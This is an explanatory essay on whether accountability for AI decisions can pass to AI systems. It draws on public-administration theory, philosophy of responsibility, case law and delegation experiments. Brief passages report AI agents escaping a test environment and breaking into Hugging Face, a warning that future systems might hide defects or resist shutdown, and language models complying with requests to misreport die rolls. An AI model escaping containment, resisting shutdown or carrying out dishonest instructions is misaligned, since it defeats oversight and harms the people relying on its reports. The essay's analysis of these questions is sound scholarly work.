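# Whether accountability for AI decisions can be delegated to AI systems

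## What accountability is and what it would mean to hand it over

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify what it has done, and the other may question the explanation, pass judgment on it and impose consequences. Ministers are accountable in this way to parliaments, doctors to disciplinary tribunals, and companies to courts. Banks, employers and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions that their staff used to make, or to prepare those decisions so fully that the staff have little left to do. This raises the question of whether an organisation that hands a decision to an AI system can also make the system accountable for it.

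The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the idea from there to its modern use, in which citizens instead call the authorities to account. He also complains that the word has become too popular to be useful, a "dustbin filled with good intentions". A review cited in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) supports his complaint, having found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations.

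### Actor, forum and consequences

Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, defined accountability narrowly enough for an observer to look for it. An *actor* has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The obligation may come from law or custom, or the actor may take it on itself, as in a voluntary audit. The forum does not have to be the party that gave the actor its powers. For example, a court can judge a minister it did not appoint.

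Consequences can include fines, criminal penalties, a forced resignation, a blocked decision or a ruined public image. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, though the forum need not actually punish anyone. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same definition to AI and says bluntly that there is no accountability without sanction. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, allow for a surrogate form of accountability where nobody can enforce a judgment, as often happens between states. The disagreement matters for AI because it is much easier to build a system that produces explanations than to say what would count as penalising it.

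### One refusal, from information to judgment

Suppose a woman applies for a loan some years after bills from a medical emergency left her bankrupt. The lender's AI system estimates from her record how likely she is to default, gives the bankruptcy heavy weight and refuses her. She complains. If the lender is accountable, the process that follows has three phases, which Cranefield and Oren adopt from the public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans.

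In the *information phase*, the lender gives its account. It discloses which data the system used, what score the system produced, what the cut-off was and who chose it, and whether any employee looked at the file. Because the case concerns a complaint, the lender must also justify treating her this way.

In the *debate phase*, the applicant, or an ombudsman acting for her, tests the account. They might ask why a bankruptcy after an illness should count the same as one after years of overspending. The lender might reply that both groups default equally often, or it might have to admit that it never checked. They might also ask whether a loan officer could have overruled the score, and whether anyone would have read a letter from her doctor.

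In the *judgment phase*, which Schillemans also calls the sanctions phase, the forum decides whether the account is good enough. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies for when it is not: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, compensating the person harmed, and changing the rules to prevent a recurrence. In the loan example, these could be a new decision, a fine, compensation for the more expensive credit she had to take elsewhere, and a system that separates medical bankruptcies from others. Kun treats the last remedy as a separate step, updating the AI system, on the ground that accountability uses judgments about the past to improve future conduct.

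It is hard to say who the actor is in this story, because many people had a hand in the refusal. Engineers at a software supplier built the model, a risk department set the cut-off, an executive approved its use, and a clerk may have sent the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or the person at the top, or any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own contribution. The last is the fairest and often the hardest to carry out. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes the aftermath of the first Ariane 5 launch in 1996, when a software fault led the rocket to destroy itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. Programmers, test engineers and managers could each have exposed the fault beforehand, but nobody held any individual or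 team directly responsible. The European Space Agency still had to answer for the loss, and engineering practice changed. For the refused loan, the lender as a company is likewise the easiest actor to identify, and whether the AI system could also count as an actor is part of what is in dispute.

It is also unclear which forum should receive the account. The applicant, a court, a financial regulator, an ombudsman, the lender's board and the press could all demand one, and they would apply different standards. Kroll shows how far these standards can diverge for a system that predicts credit risk. One can ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default, whether loan officers and applicants can work with it properly, or whether it distorts the credit market and unduly disadvantages some groups. People can object to the rule behind a score although the score is accurate. Even a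 correct refusal leaves open the question of legitimacy, which is whether the lender had the right to decide that way.

It also matters whom the forum represents. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) distinguishes the account an agent owes to whoever delegated a task to it from the account a wrongdoer owes for harm. His example is the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lending system could give thorough reports to the lender's risk department and nothing to the applicant.

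### Cause, attribution, answerability, blame and liability

Owing an account is one of several ways to be connected with an outcome, and everyday talk of "responsibility" runs them together.

The weakest connection is *causal responsibility*. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people on a bus meet, and later marry, because someone else did not take the empty seat between them. That person helped bring about the marriage but owes nobody an account of it. Something can cause an outcome much more directly and still be only causally responsible for it. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, imagines a puppy that destroys a couch. The owner can sensibly be angry, scold it and train it, but it makes no sense to demand that the puppy justify itself, because a dog cannot justify anything.

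*Attributability* means that an act or attitude expresses the agent's attitudes or character. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that this is a distinct kind of moral responsibility. One of his examples is the mother of a serial killer who cannot stop caring for her son although she judges him worthless. Her care expresses her character, but on Shoemaker's reading she has no reasons to offer for it, so there is no point in asking her to defend it. It has also harmed nobody, breaks no law and gives no ground for blame.

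*Answerability* is openness to a legitimate demand for one's reasons, whether or not one is to blame. Hubbs illustrates justification with someone who declines bacon at breakfast and, if a friend asks why, can say she is allergic to it. The choice is her own, so it is attributable to her as well as something she can be asked to explain. People in public office can be answerable for things that are not attributable to them. A minister who took up her post last week may have to explain to parliament an error that her officials made the year before. She did not cause the error, it reveals nothing about her, nobody can fairly blame her for it, and she owes no damages, but parliament may still insist on an answer because giving one is part of her job.

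*Blameworthiness* is harder to isolate. A man who badly wants to wreck his neighbour's couch but has not touched it may deserve criticism, even though he has caused no damage and owes nothing. His wish is still attributable to him, and he can be asked to defend it. Many philosophers think that blaming someone morally always partly involves demanding a justification. Dubnick uses the word more loosely, for blame that attaches to a position. In this sense, a military commander can take the blame for what soldiers did without her knowledge, whether or not she deserves it.

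*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without fault. Under strict liability, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if she took every care, and no explanation from her changes what she owes. Novelli and colleagues cite strict liability as a case in which the law holds someone accountable who is not morally responsible.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw some of these distinctions. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, which covers whatever reflects a person's evaluative judgments. She suggests that the killer's mother does have reasons for what she feels, based on their shared history, since a woman who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel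 the same. Smith concedes that examples cannot settle this. Her stronger argument is that a condition can explain someone's motives without the person being responsible for it. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer feels and does, but hardly anyone would call the sufferer responsible for having it.

Shoemaker and Smith also disagree about sanctions. Shoemaker uses "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens, to mean being open to sanction after flouting the demands that define a relationship. He compares two husbands. One buys his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is disappointed. The other has affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Smith thinks the husbands differ only in how serious their failings are. Either can be criticised because his conduct reflects his judgment of what matters, so he can be asked to defend it. If Shoemaker is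 right, an AI system might be able to give reasons and still not be a fit target for sanctions. If Smith is right, being answerable for conduct is enough to be open to moral reproach, though she allows that legal punishment may have conditions of its own.

On either view, moral answerability does not require a forum. Smith says that a person is open to demands for justification "in principle", even when nobody is in a position to make them. But for Bovens, accountability requires a particular forum that can ask for a justification. Conversely, the new minister's office makes her accountable for an error that reflects none of her judgments, though on Smith's theory she is not morally answerable for it.

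In the lending case, the AI system is one of the causes of the refusal, but it is contested whether the refusal expresses any attitude of the system's own. The lender may be liable under a statute even if none of its employees deserves blame. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, the applicant can still be entitled to an answer. Kroll cautions that a forum will find it difficult to hold the party that answers to account unless the account shows that this party caused the outcome or is culpable for it. Otherwise, a convenient component or person may end up as the scapegoat.

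### Why an explanation needs a forum

Novelli and colleagues name three conditions necessary for accountability. The first is *authority recognition*. Whoever delegates a task hands it over together with the authority to decide how to do it, and must accept the agent's power to act. The agent must accept that the forum will hold it to account, and both must accept the standards and procedures that the forum applies. Without this recognition, any account the agent gives is voluntary. The second condition, *interrogation*, is exposure to outside scrutiny, from which they conclude that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all. The third, *limitation of power*, holds when the forum can monitor and evaluate the agent's performance well enough to keep it from using the delegated power as it likes.

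Suppose the lender's system sends the applicant a full and accurate explanation: the bankruptcy lowered her score by a stated number of points, and without it she would have received the loan. But the lender has no complaints desk, and no ombudsman or court will hear her. She knows why she was refused, but all three conditions still fail. The lender recognises nobody's authority to demand more, she cannot ask why illness made no difference, and whatever she thinks of the reason, the lender can go on as before. Bovens considers transparency a precondition for accountability but not a substitute for it, because information can be published without any specific forum scrutinising it. The three conditions would still fail if the lender put the system's entire code on a website.

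Scrutiny can also fail before it starts, when no one can find out how a decision was made. Kun recounts how the Houston Independent School District used proprietary software to score teachers by the growth in their students' test results. The scores affected dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated them, so the district was holding teachers accountable with a tool it could not explain. A court eventually provided the missing forum for scrutiny. The teachers won their case about a decade after the software's introduction, and the district stopped using it.

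### Three questions in one

To ask whether accountability can be delegated to an AI system is to ask at least three things:

- Can the deciding party shed its own accountability by using the system?
- Can the system be the actor that answers?
- Can the system do part of the work, as an explainer for the actor or a checker for the forum?

Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often treat it as if it did. If the lender cannot shed its accountability, for example, it doesn't follow that the system could or could not be accountable too. Accountability often runs in chains, as when civil servants answer to a minister and the minister to parliament, and the civil servants' accountability does not release the minister. Someone could consistently hold that an AI system owes an account to the lender and that the lender owes one to the applicant.

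Suppose instead that no AI system can be an actor. An argument or a law would still be needed to establish that the lender must remain one. If courts accepted the defense that the computer made the decision, the lender would not have to answer for it, and the applicant would have no one to hold accountable. The maxim attributed to IBM, that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision, also needs a further premise, because a rule making people answer for a computer's decisions would also address the worry.

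Even if an AI system could not be the actor, it could still do plenty of work. Cranefield and Oren describe a fictional earthquake relief operation in which a human operator asks a delivery robot why its supplies arrived late. The robot reports an unmapped obstacle and a rule that stopped it from requesting a new aerial survey because its map was only two hours old. The operator changes the rule and has the mapping drones postpone their maintenance so that they can fly more often. Days later several drones stop working, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician. Software gives useful accounts throughout the story, but the operator remains accountable for the decision.

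The ability to explain a decision does not determine who owes the explanation, either. Lechterman reports the view of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an AI system can be accountable without being morally responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Bovens's definition requires more. He distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders, incentives and any other means of directing conduct. A lender that retrains its system after a bad refusal has exercised control. It would have held the system to account only if the system had been obliged to justify the refusal and could have faced consequences of its own if the justification failed.

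## What passes to a delegate and what stays with the delegator

Military officers and managers often say that a person can delegate authority but not accountability. Under United States Navy Regulations, a commanding officer may give subordinates authority over the details of running a ship but stays responsible for the whole command. Harold Koontz and Cyril O'Donnell taught managers the same doctrine in their 1955 textbook *Principles of Management*, calling it "absoluteness of responsibility". Like many older writers, they used "responsibility" for what later writers call accountability.

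Without the rule that accountability cannot be delegated, a captain whose ship ran aground could blame the officer of the watch, who could blame the helmsman, and the most junior person on the bridge would be left to answer for it. But a navy can adopt the rule for this reason without showing that delegating accountability is impossible. How far the rule holds elsewhere depends on what a delegator has to answer for.

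### Delegating to a person

Suppose the lender in the earlier example had no AI system, and its head of lending gave an experienced loan officer the authority to decide applications. The officer refuses the woman with the medical bankruptcy without opening the letter from her doctor. The officer has to explain why she judged the file as she did. The head of lending has to explain why he chose this officer, what he told her to look for, whether he left her enough time to read the files, and whether he ever checked her work. Delegating the decision made the officer accountable and changed what the head of lending must answer for, but he is still accountable too.

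Delegating can also reduce the blame he deserves. If he chose a competent officer, gave her clear instructions and checked a sample of her files each month, and she hid the letters from him, he can account for everything he did and deserves little blame. He would have no such defence if he had refused the woman himself. In common-law countries, someone who takes reasonable care in hiring an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. Blame and liability can therefore pass to a delegate, at least in part. The head of lending must still explain how he delegated, so the maxim is right about answerability, but it is wrong if it means that he is as much to blame as if he had made the decision himself.

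This relief depends on the delegate being able to take on what the delegator gives up. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that people who delegate to one another rely on institutions that can change a person's future. He imagines someone trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. The quickest way to make it finish may be to remove the diagnostic that shows something is physically wrong. A scientist tempted to do this knows that she could face personal consequences. An AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but that does not deter it when it acts. DeBardeleben calls this difference "accountability asymmetry". He allows that future systems might have a lasting interest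 in their own operation, but warns that such a system might conceal its defects or resist shutdown. Whether an AI system could ever answer for its share, as the loan officer does, is a separate question.

If the lender replaces the officer with scoring software, the head of lending still answers for choosing, instructing and supervising it. These tasks now determine more of the outcome, because a loan officer can notice that an instruction makes no sense for a particular applicant, whereas a scoring system applies its weights and cut-off to everyone. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes a similar point about public agencies, using a hypothetical city where one AI platform coordinates traffic, energy and policing. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although no single decision is clearly wrong and the system works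 as designed. An employee who reviews the outputs one by one would not find the fault, because officials settled the trade-off between efficiency and equity when they authorised the system. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that a reviewer at the end of such a process preserves accountability.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben points out that no person directed each step, but that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, had reduced its tendency to refuse such requests, and had relied on containment that failed. A forum can question OpenAI, as the delegator, about each of these choices without first deciding what the agents themselves were responsible for.

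### The argument attributed to IBM

A much-quoted page attributed to IBM draws the stricter conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can ever hold it accountable.

The evidence for the page is weak. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to a photograph that a Twitter user posted in February 2017. The user said the page came from an internal IBM training course in 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's archive several times and could not find it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. IBM's website now carries the line in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, which attributes it to a training manual. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023)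 describes it as a slide from a presentation. Both descriptions probably go back to the same photograph.

Contributors to Metabunk, a discussion forum, have transcribed other text that shows faintly through the paper in the photograph. According to the transcription, the course described a computer's "mandate" under three headings. Its authority was whatever its social environment granted it, its responsibility was to perform as the programmer had directed, and its accountability was "none whatsoever". Nobody can now check the transcription against the original. If it is right, the trainers were applying the managers' doctrine that authority and accountability belong together, and had concluded that a computer could have authority without accountability. The photograph is reasonable evidence that somebody made this argument in a training room, but it does little to show that the argument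 was ever IBM policy.

The further premise that the argument needs is about who may make decisions, and there are at least two candidates:

- Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
- For every management decision, somebody must be accountable.

The page's conclusion follows only if whatever makes a decision must itself be accountable for it. If it is enough for somebody to be accountable, a manager can install the computer and answer for its decisions. A Metabunk contributor makes this objection, saying that whoever delegated their authority to the tool is certainly accountable.

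There are two good reasons to want the decider to be accountable. The first is deterrence, since a person who expects to answer for a decision may take more care over it. DeBardeleben thinks that making the company liable only partly replaces this deterrent. Liability gives the company a reason to build in precautions, but unless the company does so before the system acts, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". The second reason is that the decider usually knows most about why it made the decision. When the decider cannot explain its decision, the people around it may be able to describe how they chose and tested it, but not why it refused a particular applicant.

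Neither reason supports a ban on every computer decision. A school with more applicants than places may allocate the places by lot. Nobody can hold the draw to account, but parents can ask why the school used a lottery and whether it ran the draw fairly, and there is nothing else about the outcome to explain. A loan refusal is different, because the woman can reasonably ask why her illness made no difference. Saying that the lender chose a good system doesn't answer her. So the most defensible premise requires somebody who can explain the particular decision and who had enough control to prevent it or put it right. This is stricter than requiring only that somebody be accountable, but it doesn't require that person to be the decider.

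On that premise, a computer may make some management decisions and not others, depending on what the people behind it can explain and undo. DeBardeleben's own proposals are closer to this than to a ban. He would limit an agent's authority according to how much harm it could do and how easily someone could reverse it, and he would not let the process that proposes an action be its only approver and auditor. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, mixes the two premises. Collard argues that organisations cannot delegate accountability to an algorithm, and also that an AI agent must never have autonomy over high-stakes decisions because it cannot be accountable. But if the organisation stays accountable, someone is already accountable for the agent's decisions, so the ban needs a different justification, such as the damage an agent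 could do before anyone noticed.

### Which legal forms fit software

Courts and legislatures have divided responsibility between delegators and delegates for centuries, and some of their solutions apply to AI systems better than others.

Administrative law presumes against sub-delegation. An official to whom a statute gives a power must use it personally, unless the statute allows the official to pass it on, because the legislature chose that official to hold it. The same reasoning applies to software, which the legislature did not choose either. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for officials who instruct it on Australian bills, a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The bill must also nominate, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility, usually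 the minister or the head of the agency. A clause then typically treats the system's decisions as that person's own.

Ministers could not do their jobs if they had to take every decision personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company whose factory the government had requisitioned in wartime complained that an official had made the decision. The English Court of Appeal held that when a civil servant acts in a minister's name, the act is the minister's. In law the minister has delegated nothing, and must answer to Parliament for the decision and, if the official was too junior, for leaving it to them. The Australian clause applies a similar rule to software by statute. It is doubtful that the common-law rule would cover software without one. A department controls its software at least as closely as its staff, but a civil servant can consider a case on the minister's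 behalf, and it is not obvious that a program can.

Vicarious liability fits less well. It makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This requires a wrongdoer other than the employer, and a program is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. Courts have instead treated computers as tools and their output as the act of whoever uses them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, gives several examples. A United States appeals court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A judge in British Columbia wrote that "[l]iability is not avoided by automating the actions in question."

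When a claim depends on negligence, a company could owe a customer less for the same loss after automating a task. If a careless employee gives a customer wrong advice, the employer is liable even if it trained her well. If a program gives the same advice, the customer may have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the program.

A non-delegable duty avoids this problem in part and comes closest to the maxim. Despite the name, whoever owes the duty may delegate the task, but they must ensure that whoever performs it takes care. The delegator is therefore liable even for an independent contractor's negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the United Kingdom Supreme Court held that a school authority could owe such a duty to a girl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. The duty suits software because it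 attaches to the service, regardless of who or what provides it. If the authority had left poolside supervision to an AI system, it could not defend itself merely by showing that it had bought a reputable product. A court would still need a standard for careless performance by a machine, and might use what a competent lifeguard would have done.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to Business Law Today, the chatbot's answer was that a customer could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within ninety days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

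Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In the passage Sookman quotes, the tribunal says Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

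The decision is clear on whether a company can avoid liability by blaming its software, but commentators have reason to quote it cautiously. It came from a tribunal, not a court. Hedley (2024), writing to other private lawyers in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the analysis rather superficial. Daly (2024), replying under the same title, noted that an employee represented the airline because parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, so the tribunal may never have heard the airline's best case. The airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is ordinarily liable for what its agents tell customers on the company's behalf. The tribunal also did not have to consider whether a sophisticated AI system could be responsible alongside its operator. According to a Canadian Bar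 Association article that Sookman cites, the chatbot was not built with AI.

Sookman mainly regrets that the tribunal hardly explained why Air Canada was negligent. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. He suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the system and argued that the wrong answer did not result from carelessness. A better-prepared company might succeed with that defence, and a customer with the same loss would then recover nothing in negligence.

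### Pintarich and the decision that nobody made

In Moffatt's case, everyone agreed that the airline's website had given the advice. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office went further and denied that it had made a decision at all.

In November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The statute gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer named Celantano could exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. After speaking to Pintarich, Celantano entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the Deputy Commissioner agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January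 2015, a sum "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

Celantano later testified that he had only meant to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax itself, and that he had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much interest. In May 2016, according to *'It is a bad look'*, the tax office wrote that it had sent the letter in error, and demanded about $361,000 within fourteen days. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

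All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision generally involves both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an outward act. Celantano had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The majority acknowledged that this might seem unfair and that people need to be able to rely on official letters, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

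Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had authority, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. In Kerr's view, officials could not disown a letter because its text differed from what they had in mind, just as they could not if a typist had introduced an error and they had signed without checking. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" and doubted that cases like this would stay rare, because government computers already made decisions in bulk.

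The program only filled in a template, so the case does not show how a court would treat an AI system that weighed the request itself. The majority also accepted that its description of a decision might not apply to every legal issue. Its reasoning still creates a problem for accountability. If a decision needs a mental process and no person goes through one, an agency may be able to say that it made no decision that it must stand by or that a court can review. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on administrative law, uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision".

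The clauses that OPC recommends avoid the problem by treating a system's output as the decision of a nominated person. They might not have helped Pintarich, because no statute had authorised a template to waive interest. They also make the nominated person answerable for decisions he or she may never have seen. This is a sensible way to ensure there is a defendant, but that person may not be able to explain the decisions well.

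Australia has no general law on automated decisions yet. In July 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, had been unlawful, and it recommended a legislated framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and has since said it will develop such a framework. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP introduced her own version, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

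Legislators differ on how far automation may replace human judgment. A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme would permit automation even where officials exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments or form "states of mind", according to Barlow's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*. Parliament would then supply by statute the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority found missing. People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) asks instead for rules that would keep automation out of complex cases and decisions to remove supports essential to a person's health. In aged care, a bill from a group of senators would require an assessment tool to support human assessors' judgment and not replace it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*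 describes that bill as having passed only the upper house.

### What delegators want from a machine

The maxim would matter less if people gave machines only instructions they would be willing to carry out themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and were paid for each number they reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could profit by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, with different ways of instructing it.

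| Method | What the participant did | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Set the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three datasets, with honest, partly inflated or always-six reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

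A person who writes a rule has to state the lie, such as "report a six when the roll is a two", while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it. Köbis and colleagues think that less explicit methods make cheating morally easier because they preserve plausible deniability. The results support this explanation, although honesty also fell under explicit rules. The researchers had not expected that, and deniability explains it less well. The dial was also a strict test of honesty, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported numbers directly.

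In a second experiment, with 801 participants, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine. The researchers predicted that more people would do so when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer, so the results do not show that people delegate in order to cheat. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as before. Many people seem willing to take advantage of a vague instruction when they have one, but not to go out of their way to find one. This is a strong reason to hold delegators answerable for giving vague instructions. If a company could escape questions by setting a profit target and leaving the method to the machine, careless instructions would give it a better excuse than careful ones.

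People also use human delegates this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who chose someone else to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. As its title indicates, the paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative when a group must act together to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation evidently depends on the task and on what the delegator has to specify.

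Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine delegates. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they would have earned more by complying. Given such requests, the large language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each participant's instructions, but a delegator who wanted the machine to cheat would have no reason to add one.

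## Responsibility gaps

A lender that carefully delegates loan decisions to an AI system may deserve little blame when the system still treats an applicant badly. If the system, unlike a loan officer, cannot be blamed for its part, then nobody seems to be to blame for the harm. This is called a *responsibility gap*.

### Matthias's argument

The idea goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

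1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns in operation cannot predict what it will do, so they lack that control.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks the control condition works well for ordinary machines. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that states what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

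Learning machines break this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour can change after testing. It will also make mistakes, because it learns partly by trial and error. Matthias imagines a learning lift system that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average. Matthias replies that this does not rule out a particular error, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. A human expert cannot always supervise the machine either. Matthias gives the example, among others, of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist.

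He says little to defend the third premise. He attributes the errors to the machine, but adds that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship, so it does not matter whether the machine is really intelligent. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper, although a solution to one may not help with the other.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning against autonomous weapons. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee the choice, its commander did not make it, and there is no point in punishing a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow added the premise that fighting justly requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning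 machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws.

Both arguments are about blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four gaps, of which this is only one:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain what happened to those it affected, because they do not understand it themselves.
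- In a *public accountability gap*, officials cannot explain a decision to the citizens or institutions entitled to ask about it.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use a system do not know, or do not accept, that preventing harm is their job.

A lender could have the last three gaps without the first. If its managers bought a system they did not understand and never asked who was supposed to monitor it, they are plainly to blame.

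### Whether anyone has enough control

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that nobody has control. A commander may not choose an autonomous weapon's targets, but she chooses whether to send it, and the prisoners it killed would have lived if she had not. Officers have the same kind of control over soldiers, who also make their own decisions. An officer who sends troops with a record of atrocities into a village bears some responsibility for what they do there.

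Control over deployment is not enough for responsibility on Matthias's account, which also requires knowledge. But a person can know that a system may cause harm without knowing when it will. The designers of the cancer system chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. They knew that some healthy patients would be wrongly diagnosed, but not which ones. A clinic that uses the system can be asked whether the trade-off was worth it, whether it warned patients and whether it arranged second tests. An error rate does not predict individual errors, as Matthias rightly says, but knowing the rate can be enough knowledge for responsibility, because people often answer for risks they took without knowing whom they would hurt.

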